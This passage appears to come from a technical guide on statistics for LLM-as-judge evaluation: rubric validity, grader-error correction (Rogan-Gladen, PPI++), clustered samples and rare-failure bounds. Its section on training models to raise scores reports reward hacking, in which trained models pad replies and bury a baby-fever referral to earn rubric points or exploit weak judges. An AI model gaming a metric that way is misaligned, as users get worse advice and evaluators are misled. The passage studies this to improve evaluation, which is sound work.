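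The researchers split the original advantage over guessing into a part L that comes with length and a remainder Q. If reversing the lengths reverses only L, then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent output 57.0% of the time. This is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the rubric figure comes from a different set of pairs and may also depend on length. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for the share of the advantage not associated with length is 6% to 57%. Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, because a longer memo can contain more useful analysis, even if the model lengthened it on request.

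Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. The groups are small, but if more senior lawyers are better judges, this pattern suggests that the intended order was not simply the true order of quality.

The rubrics came from a single company, and Nagl objects that nobody had validated them against graded answers. One rubric had 26 criteria, but another had only two, and two criteria leave little room to separate three levels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these rubrics missed differences that lawyers noticed, but weaker evidence that comparison measures legal quality better than any rubric could.

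### Scoring against ranking

In an October 2026 review of legal grading, Nagl calls comparing answers with each other the strongest challenge to rubrics when the aim is ranking, but still recommends rubrics for exams. With a rubric, a candidate can check the standard, how the grader applied it and how the grade follows. A candidate who is told only that their script was judged worse than most others has nothing specific to contest. The script's rank would also change if stronger candidates sat the exam.

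Errors are easier to find in a standard that can be audited, although this does not make the standard correct. In *JudgmentBench*, the researchers could count the ties and check the deductions because they had scores for each criterion. But to learn why the lawyers preferred one output to another, the researchers had to rerun comparisons with new outputs.

Nagl also points to evidence that scoring and pairwise comparison can perform equally well. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM grading on exams in four subjects at US law schools. According to Nagl, GPT-5's grades for the 205 scripts correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's own rubric. GPT-5 did no better when it used the rubric to compare scripts in pairs than when it scored them one at a time. On these exams, having the rubric mattered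 more than the choice between scoring and comparing. But the professors who wrote the rubrics also gave the reference grades, which probably favoured any grader that used the rubrics.

A ranking also leaves open whether any of the outputs is acceptable, and the usual mathematics shows why more comparisons cannot help. The Bradley-Terry model, which Yang and colleagues used to pool the lawyers' preferences, gives each option a strength θ:

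chance that i beats j = e^θᵢ ÷ (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Adding the same number to every reply's strength θ doesn't change the chance that one reply is preferred to another, so preferences determine only the differences between strengths. Ten safe replies could produce the same preferences as ten that all recommend ibuprofen.

One remedy is to include a reply that doctors consider just good enough and accept only replies that beat it. This brings back an absolute standard, which someone has to justify as they would a pass mark. A rubric needs the same justification, since a score of 0.8 can't be taken to mean "safe for parents" until someone has checked replies at that level.

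### Predicting an outside outcome

The last link in the argument is the one that researchers test least often. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, tested it on a Chinese matchmaking platform whose customers are parents looking for partners for their adult children. They sampled 60 conversations between parents and human sales agents, 25 that ended in a purchase and 35 that did not. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, and the researchers correlated the scores with whether the parent paid:

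| Dimension | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 0.272 |

Only the first two correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven dimensions. The total score predicted purchases less well than either of those dimensions alone, which the researchers attribute to its including dimensions that have little to do with buying. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the gap between the total's correlation (0.272) and the best dimension's (0.368) could be due to chance, and with 60 conversations it easily could be. Changing the weights to 40% for pacing and none for memory raised the total's correlation to 0.351,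 still no better than the best single dimension.

The researchers say that memory scores failed to predict purchases because memory is irrelevant to purchases, not because the judge measured it badly. But a judge that scored memory almost at random would also produce a correlation near zero, so the result is consistent with either explanation. The correlation of 0.354 for pacing also does not show that better pacing causes sales. A parent who already intends to buy makes an agent's timing look good, and the study did not control for this.

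An earlier pilot with 14 conversations gave a misleading result because it mixed human agents with an AI agent. Conversations that ended without a sale had a higher average score than those that ended with one, 2.70 against 2.48. The researchers had taken the human conversations from completed sales and the AI conversations from those with high engagement. The AI scored well on memory but made none of the three sales in the analysis, which was enough to reverse the pattern. In the larger sample, which included only human agents, higher scores went with more sales.

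An outside outcome also needs its own validity argument. A purchase matters to the platform, but an agent can make a sale by pressuring an anxious parent into a subscription, which doesn't serve the parent well. For the hospital, the number of parents who follow the chatbot's advice would be a poor criterion unless the advice was right.

### Training a model to raise the score

Even a well-validated rubric score can stop tracking quality once a developer trains a model to raise it. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each request, a judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score was validated on replies that had not been optimised to raise it, and it may no longer correlate with quality in the replies that training produces.

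*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether rubric scores track quality on medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to earn points on rubrics, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. The coverage score used the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. The appropriateness score used the physicians' consensus criteria that the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

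| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on weighted sums | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Judged by the coverage score alone, the trained model improved, but its replies were about four times as long as before. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

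A weighted sum encourages this behaviour. If the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and all the weights are positive, its expected score is

Σwᵢpᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ

A given increase in any pᵢ raises the score in proportion to that criterion's weight, however hard the increase is to achieve. Reminding a parent about fluids is easy, but judging how urgent the case is takes medical reasoning, so a model can gain more by adding reminders. The researchers tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more specific item, without any analysis, raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

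In the grouped version, a reply gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a serious failure described for that group. Improving on one criterion therefore adds little to the score while the model rarely meets the others. If a group has three criteria and the model meets two of them 30% of the time each, independently, then always meeting the third gets it only 9% of the group's points on average. The drawback is the loss of partial credit. If one group required a doctor's visit and no ibuprofen, and another required warning signs and advice on feeding, answers A and B would both score zero.

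Grouping raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over ordinary rubric training but left it well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model scored high partly because it gave cautious replies, which missed most of the detailed criteria, so it was not better in every respect. An LLM judge, not clinicians, assigned both scores. Two judges working without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs. But both usually preferred the trained model in dialogue and creative writing, so training on a rubric does not always make answers worse.

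A trained model might be exploiting the judge's mistakes, the rubric's gaps or both. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training the same model with a weak judge and with a strong one. They counted how often three leading models all rejected the credit that the model had just started to earn on a criterion. On medical questions, the share of rejected credit rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

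Using a better judge in training did not make up for what the rubric missed. The three leading models preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when they applied the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including certain content, and less than 9% depended on whether statements were true or whether the answer avoided something. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and models made all the judgments.

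The two studies disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. Its best evidence is that grouping the same criteria, without rewording them, recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. The formula is therefore part of the cause, but most of the loss remains open to other explanations, including missing criteria.

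A developer who trains on a rubric cannot use the same kind of rubric to tell whether the model improved. Both studies detected the decline with judgments that were not used in training. Such judgments remain informative only as long as nobody trains on them.

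## Estimating how often a model does something

Before a hospital releases a chatbot for parents, it needs to know how often the chatbot recommends ibuprofen for babies too young to take it. The share of replies that a judge flags is only a first estimate, because the judge makes mistakes and the replies are a sample.

### Defining the rate

Suppose 80% of parents ask a short, vague question and 20% ask a detailed one. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen in 6% of its replies to vague questions and 1% of its replies to detailed ones. The overall rate for parents is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%. A test set with equal numbers of vague and detailed questions would give 3.5%, even with a perfect grader. A developer who knows the real mix can reweight the results, but one who doesn't should make claims only about the test set.

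The rate also depends on whether the developer counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a result from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, there could have been from 4 to 20, or 0.2% to 1.2% of responses. Users receive individual responses, so a claim about their risk requires the number of harmful responses.

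### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader flags some real violations and some clean outputs, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The only unknown is the true rate, if the grader's error rates are known. Collecting the terms that contain it gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for it gives

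true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.94, and it flagged 10.2% of the 1,000 outputs. The correction gives (0.102 + 0.94 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.042 ÷ 0.84 = 0.05, which is the true rate of 5%.

Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. False positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 37.5% for this grader.

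*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier that flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. Correcting for the classifier's errors raised the estimate only to 26.5%, mainly because false flags and missed flaws happened to nearly cancel out. The paper attributes the small change to the classifier's high specificity of 0.942. But with the same specificity and its sensitivity of 0.825, the classifier would flag 9.6% of add-ons if only 5% had flaws, nearly twice the true rate.

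### Where the error rates come from

Developers estimate the error rates from a calibration set, in which each output has both the grader's verdict and a reference label. The violations in the set give the sensitivity, and the clean outputs give the specificity. Both are estimates, so their uncertainty has to go into the interval around the corrected rate. In the formula that Lee and colleagues use, the variance of that rate is approximately

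[f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate among n judged outputs, p is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set has m₀ clean outputs and m₁ violations. For the example, leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the formula gives these intervals around 5%:

| Judged outputs | Calibration set | 95% interval |
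|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Error rates known exactly | 2.8% to 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 violations, 100 clean | 0% to 10.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 violations, 100 clean | 0% to 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 20 violations, 180 clean | 0.4% to 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 violations, 1,900 clean | 2.4% to 7.6% |

Judging a thousand times as many outputs barely narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Labels on clean outputs are the most useful here, because 95% of outputs are clean and so a small error in estimating specificity greatly changes the estimated number of false flags. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

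They also simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 runs, the corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. An ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

The calibration outputs must also resemble the outputs being judged. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested one automatic scorer on two samples of model responses. The scorer's F1 score was 0.669 on 550 responses that included many difficult cases, and 0.916 on 288 responses balanced across models and prompts. Hard cases help reveal a grader's faults, but error rates measured on them are wrong for ordinary outputs.

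### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures how much the judge overcounts on a labelled sample and subtracts that from the flagged rate on the rest:

estimate = flagged rate on unlabelled outputs − (flagged rate − true rate on labelled outputs)

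Suppose doctors label 200 replies and find 12 violations (6%), while the judge flags 22 of the same replies (11%). The judge overcounts by 5 percentage points. If it flags 10.2% of another 1,000 replies, the corrected estimate is 10.2% − 5 points = 5.2%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the doctors' labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusual sample:

estimate = true rate on labelled outputs + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled outputs − flagged rate on labelled outputs)

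The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. For this judge, the best value is about 0.36, so the estimate is 6% + 0.36 × (10.2% − 11%) = 5.7%. The judge flagged a slightly larger share of the labelled replies than of the others, which suggests that violations were slightly overrepresented in the labelled sample.

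In January 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with Rogan-Gladen. They proved that, in large samples, ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be with the same data. Applying their formulas to the ibuprofen example, with 1,000 judged replies and 200 randomly chosen labelled ones, gives these typical intervals around a true rate of 5%:

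| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.4% to 9.6% |
| PPI | 1.1% to 8.9% |
| The 200 labels alone | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| PPI++ | 2.5% to 7.5% |

Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI both give worse estimates than ignoring the judge and counting the violations the doctors found. PPI++ does slightly better than the labels alone. A developer who has already paid for 200 random labels should therefore check whether the judge improves the estimate.

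Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, a task unlike rubric grading. They had 414 to 494 votes for each pair of models and used a random 10% as the calibration set. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. An interval 0.96 wide covers almost every possible win rate. However, the judges were poor. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, and guessing would give 1. By a simple calculation, the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide on their own, so these judges seem to have added nothing.

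Lee and colleagues similarly found that, on votes from the same website, none of the seven judges they tested made the Rogan-Gladen correction more precise than using the human labels directly. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile.

Rogan-Gladen's main advantage is that it can reuse a calibration set whose base rate differs from that of the judged outputs. Suppose half of the labelled replies are violations, because the developer wanted enough of them to measure sensitivity. The judge flags 48% of this set, 2 points fewer than the true 50%. Ordinary PPI would add those 2 points to the flagged rate of 10.2% and give 12.2%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected rate. Rogan-Gladen still gives 5%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. PPI also works if the developer knows how the labelled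 sample was chosen and reweights it to match the judged outputs.

### When correction fails

The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is Youden's J. If J is 0.10, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. If J is 0, the judge does no better than chance and no correction is possible.

A corrected rate can have a very wide interval even when the judge performs well above chance. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) had 17 language models discuss statements from questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes. Three LLM judges rated each response, which counted as authoritarian only if all three rated it authoritarian. This strict rule gave a false-positive rate of 0.03 but a sensitivity of only 0.38. The corrected rate for EuroLLM 9B was 52.1%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. That estimate implies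 that the judges flagged about 21% of its responses, so if their true sensitivity were 0.21, every response would have been authoritarian.

The correction gives a negative number when the flagged rate is below the grader's false-positive rate. It is reasonable to report such an estimate as zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the ibuprofen judge flagged 5% of 1,000 replies and its error rates were estimated from 100 violations and 100 clean replies, the corrected rate would be −1.2%, but the interval would extend up to about 4.6%.

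The release gate for the coffee-ordering agent flagged no conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a gate flags nothing, the correction formula gives zero or less, however many defects there are. They also calculate that if such a gate flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate might be anywhere from 29% to 56%. This range is only illustrative, because nobody had measured the gate's specificity and its sensitivity came from counting types of defect instead of conversations.

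When a behaviour is rare, the corrected rate is extremely sensitive to errors in the judge's assumed specificity. If the chatbot recommends ibuprofen in 0.1% of replies, and the developer believes the judge's specificity is 0.94 when it is 0.93, the corrected rate will be about 1.3%, 13 times the true rate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) ran into this problem when looking for harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, where about one report in a thousand describes a case. The study therefore applied the correction only within a preselected group of reports where apparent cases were about a thousand times as common. This makes the corrected count more stable but does not account for cases outside that group.

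### Why comparing models is harder

If a judge's error rates differ between two models, the judge can create an apparent difference between the models or hide a real one. In the earlier example, both models violate a rule in 5% of outputs, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both. But it flags 10.2% of the first model's outputs and 14.0% of the second's, because its specificity is 0.94 on the first and 0.90 on the second.

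For each model, the judge's overcount is

(1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) − (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

This is 5.2 points for the first model and 9.0 for the second, and the difference accounts for the whole 3.8-point gap. The second model could look worse even if it were safer. If its true violation rate were 3%, the judge would still flag 12.4% of its outputs.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* points out that testing on more tasks makes this mistaken conclusion more precise but no less biased. With 1,000 outputs per model, the 95% interval for the false gap would be about 0.9 to 6.7 points; with 10,000, about 2.9 to 4.7.

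Correcting both models' rates with the first model's error rates widens the false gap from 3.8 to 4.5 points, because the first model's rate becomes 5% and the second's becomes (0.14 − 0.06) ÷ 0.84 = 9.5%. Using a separate calibration set for each model solves the problem in principle. With the second model's own specificity of 0.90, its corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 5%, the same as the first model's.

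Fiedler tested shared and separate calibration on the exam questions where one judge was close to guessing on Gemma's biology answers but not on Qwen's. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
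| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

On biology, the shared correction showed Gemma 33 points behind when it was ahead. Separate calibration removed the false certainty, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

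The mathematics results show that using one calibration set for two models can be misleading even when a check finds no clear difference in the judge's J. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still produced a clear difference between the two models, which were nearly equal.

The same problem affects comparisons between prompts. In October 2026, Crayton published a study of six models' answers to questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. A follow-up message either neutrally asked the model to reconsider or insisted that the thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. An automatic scorer found unsupported claims in 51.0% of responses to the insistent message and 39.7% of responses to the neutral one.

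Crayton then applied a separate Rogan-Gladen correction to each kind of message, and the difference fell to 3.2 points (95% interval −14.6 to 19.7). The scorer's specificity was 0.821 for the insistent message and 0.960 for the neutral one, but these estimates came from only 28 and 25 responses without unsupported claims. With so few labels, the correction could not show whether insisting had an effect.

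Labelling the same cases directly worked much better. An LLM rater read the responses to both messages for 300 matched cases and found a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. A second LLM rater found a difference of 10.7 points. Insisting therefore probably increased unsupported claims, though no human checked the reference labels. When a conclusion depends on the difference between two rates, labelling matched outputs from both conditions is safer than correcting each rate separately.

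### Repeated responses to the same prompt

Developers often sample several responses to each prompt, because this takes less work than writing new prompts. But responses to one prompt tend to be alike. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that these responses share the prompt's topic, difficulty and any influence it has on the model. For example, if a question mentions ibuprofen in the cupboard, the chatbot may recommend it in most of its replies.

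The standard adjustment uses the within-prompt correlation ρ, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts. With m responses to each prompt,

effective sample size = number of responses ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If a developer samples ten responses to each of ten prompts and ρ, the correlation between responses to the same prompt, is 0.5, the effective sample size is 100 ÷ 5.5, or about 18. For an observed rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 18 points, compared with 8 for 100 independent responses. Sampling more responses to the same ten prompts cannot raise the effective size above 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. One response to each of 100 prompts would give an effective size of 100.

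In real tests, responses to the same prompt can be correlated enough to make the effective sample size much smaller than the number of responses. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when chatbots name individual people, collected 2,400 responses, 20 per prompt. The within-prompt correlation was 0.258, so the responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to show one behaviour brings out another, using ten questions with ten responses each. The error bars show how much the rate of the second behaviour varied when the same ten questions were repeated, but not how much it would change with ten different ones. The main finding probably holds, because the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of responses after the full training and in none of the comparison models' responses. But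 23% is a poor estimate of how often that model would show the behaviour on other questions.

One remedy is to calculate the rate for each prompt and base the margin of error on how those rates vary. Another is a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole prompts with all their responses. Neither works well with very few prompts. *GYROval* (2026) reports that standard methods for clustered data understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, and gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. A developer with ten prompts therefore needs to add more.

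Calibration sets have the same problem, because a judge may repeat a mistake on similar outputs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a classifier's accuracy can vary between the people whose texts it labels, which widens the interval around its error rates. If 200 calibration labels come from ten prompts, the estimate of the judge's specificity is less certain than it would be with 200 independent labels.

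Having the judge rate the same output again adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten repeated ratings of one item gave as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

A comparison of two models is more precise, though, when both answer the same prompts. A difficult prompt affects both, so comparing their responses prompt by prompt removes much of the variation.

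### What to report

A reader should be able to tell what the rate counts, how the developer measured it and how wrong it might be. For the chatbot, a good report would contain details like these:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | The reply recommends ibuprofen for a baby under three months old |
| Input population | Questions that parents of such babies asked the chatbot in March |
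| Sample | 1,200 questions chosen at random, with one reply to each |
| Grader | The judge's model version, prompt and cut-off |
| Raw result | The judge flagged 102 of 1,000 replies |
| Calibration set | Doctors labelled the other 200 replies, which were a random selection |
| Grader's errors | The judge caught 9 of 10 violations and passed 179 of 190 clean replies |
| Estimate | 5.1% by PPI++, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 7.6% |
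| What the interval includes | Chance in the choice of questions and labelled replies, but not mistakes by the doctors |

Counts of the grader's errors are more informative than percentages alone, because readers can tell from "9 of 10", but not from "90%", that the sensitivity is a rough estimate. If some questions had several replies, the report should also state the number of questions and how the interval accounts for the repetition.

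A report can lead with either the raw or the corrected rate, but it should give both. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, leads with two uncorrected figures, one counting only the violations that a program can verify and the other adding those that only a judge flagged. It gives the corrected rate separately, as a check on how much the judge's errors matter. This suits a study with a small calibration set because readers can see how much the result depends on the correction.

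For a comparison of models, Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J and its interval. If J is low or differs between the models, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

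## Rare failures and untested inputs

Suppose doctors read 1,000 of a chatbot's replies to parents, and none recommends ibuprofen for a baby too young to take it. A chatbot that makes this mistake once in 2,000 replies on average would still pass this test 61% of the time. If it then sent one reply to each of a million parents, about 500 of them would get the dangerous advice.

### The rule of three

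If each reply independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test of n replies finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 replies without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, so the result is compatible with up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The rule assumes that replies are independent, so 100 replies to each of ten questions would justify a much weaker claim.

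*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper by Eypasch and colleagues, who urged researchers to report an upper bound on the risk of complications that have not yet occurred.

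An imperfect judge weakens the bound. If an LLM judge catches only half of all failures, the rate at which it flags replies correctly is half the failure rate. No flags in 1,000 replies then limits the failure rate to about 0.6%, or 6,000 in a million uses. In general,

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × sensitivity)

For a rare failure, the estimate of sensitivity may rest on only a handful of known examples.

Testing for several kinds of failure also loosens the bound on each. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) covers software that must get amounts, currencies and other details right before it can work unsupervised. To be 95% confident in ten such bounds at once, an evaluator can allow each a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Since ln 0.005 is about −5.3, each bound becomes about 5.3 ÷ n, or 0.53% after 1,000 clean results.

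Common test sets are large enough to rule out frequent failures but too small to rule out rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examined eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have a 12% chance of completing that set without a failure, and a 59% chance with a set of 520. Reducing the chance of seeing no failures to 5% takes 2,995 prompts. The same threshold takes 299 prompts for a failure rate of 1% and about 300,000 for a rate of one in 100,000.

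### Unlikely responses and unusual inputs

A failure rate of one in 10,000 can arise in two very different ways. The chatbot might have a one in 10,000 chance of recommending ibuprofen whenever a parent asks about a fever. Or it might recommend ibuprofen every time for one question in 10,000, perhaps one that mentions an unusual brand name, and never for the others. Parents would get the bad advice equally often, but some tests would find only the first kind of failure:

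| Test | Chance of finding an unlikely response | Chance of finding an unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 replies to one ordinary question | 95% | 0% |
| 100 replies to each of 300 random questions | 95% | 3% |
| One reply to each of 30,000 random questions | 95% | 95% |

Resampling one prompt shows only the responses the model might give to that prompt. If a failure occurs only on certain unusual inputs and the prompt is not one of them, more samples will never reveal it.

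Resampling finds many failures of the first kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. For each request, they generated one response using the model's most probable wording, then sampled 10,000 responses at random. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

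The judge's mistakes may account for part of that rise. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would, on average, flag at least one response to 63% of requests that never produce a harmful one. Even excellent specificity is not enough with that many samples, so someone needs to read the flagged responses.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, also argues for resampling. In a first experiment with 100 responses per prompt, between 5.5% and 7.6% of responses failed, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. Broadwater concludes that tests with only a few samples per prompt substantially underestimate the risk. Such tests do undercount the prompts that can fail, since three samples of a prompt that fails 5% of the time would show no failure 86% of the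 time. But they don't bias the overall failure rate, which even one response per prompt estimates correctly on average, though with more noise.

Wu and Hilton (2024) study the second kind of rarity in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They removed all randomness from the model's responses, so that each input either always produced a chosen word or never did. They chose words that appeared for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Ordinary sampling with about 65,000 model calls would almost never have found an input that produced the chosen word.

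The best methods used importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the event and then corrects for the oversampling. Another method fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated from it. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling, and it does not require finding an input that fails. The models had at most four layers, and the inputs were strings of independently chosen words or characters, so the test conditions were very different from a parent asking a modern chatbot a question.

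People can also search for failing inputs, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure does not show how probable it is. A search that finds no failures can still be strong evidence of safety. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the team has a 10% chance of failing against an unsafe model and a 90% chance against an acceptable one. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team tried, and the 90% has to come from testing the team on a model known to have the fault.

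### Forecasting the riskiest question

A developer may want to know about failures too rare to appear in any affordable test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed measuring how close each test question comes to producing a failure, then extrapolating from the riskiest ones. The method has four steps:

1. Sample questions from the population and estimate, for each one, the probability p that a response fails.
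2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the score that one question in n would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that, according to the line fitted to 1,000 test questions, one question in 100 fails more than 0.1% of the time and one in 1,000 fails more than 1% of the time. For these failure probabilities p, −ln p is 6.9 and 4.6. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by the same factor, two-thirds. One question in 10,000 should therefore fail at least 4.6% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 13% of the time. A hospital that expects 100,000 questions can plan for one that fails about one time in eight, although no test question was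 nearly that risky.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts outside that range must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

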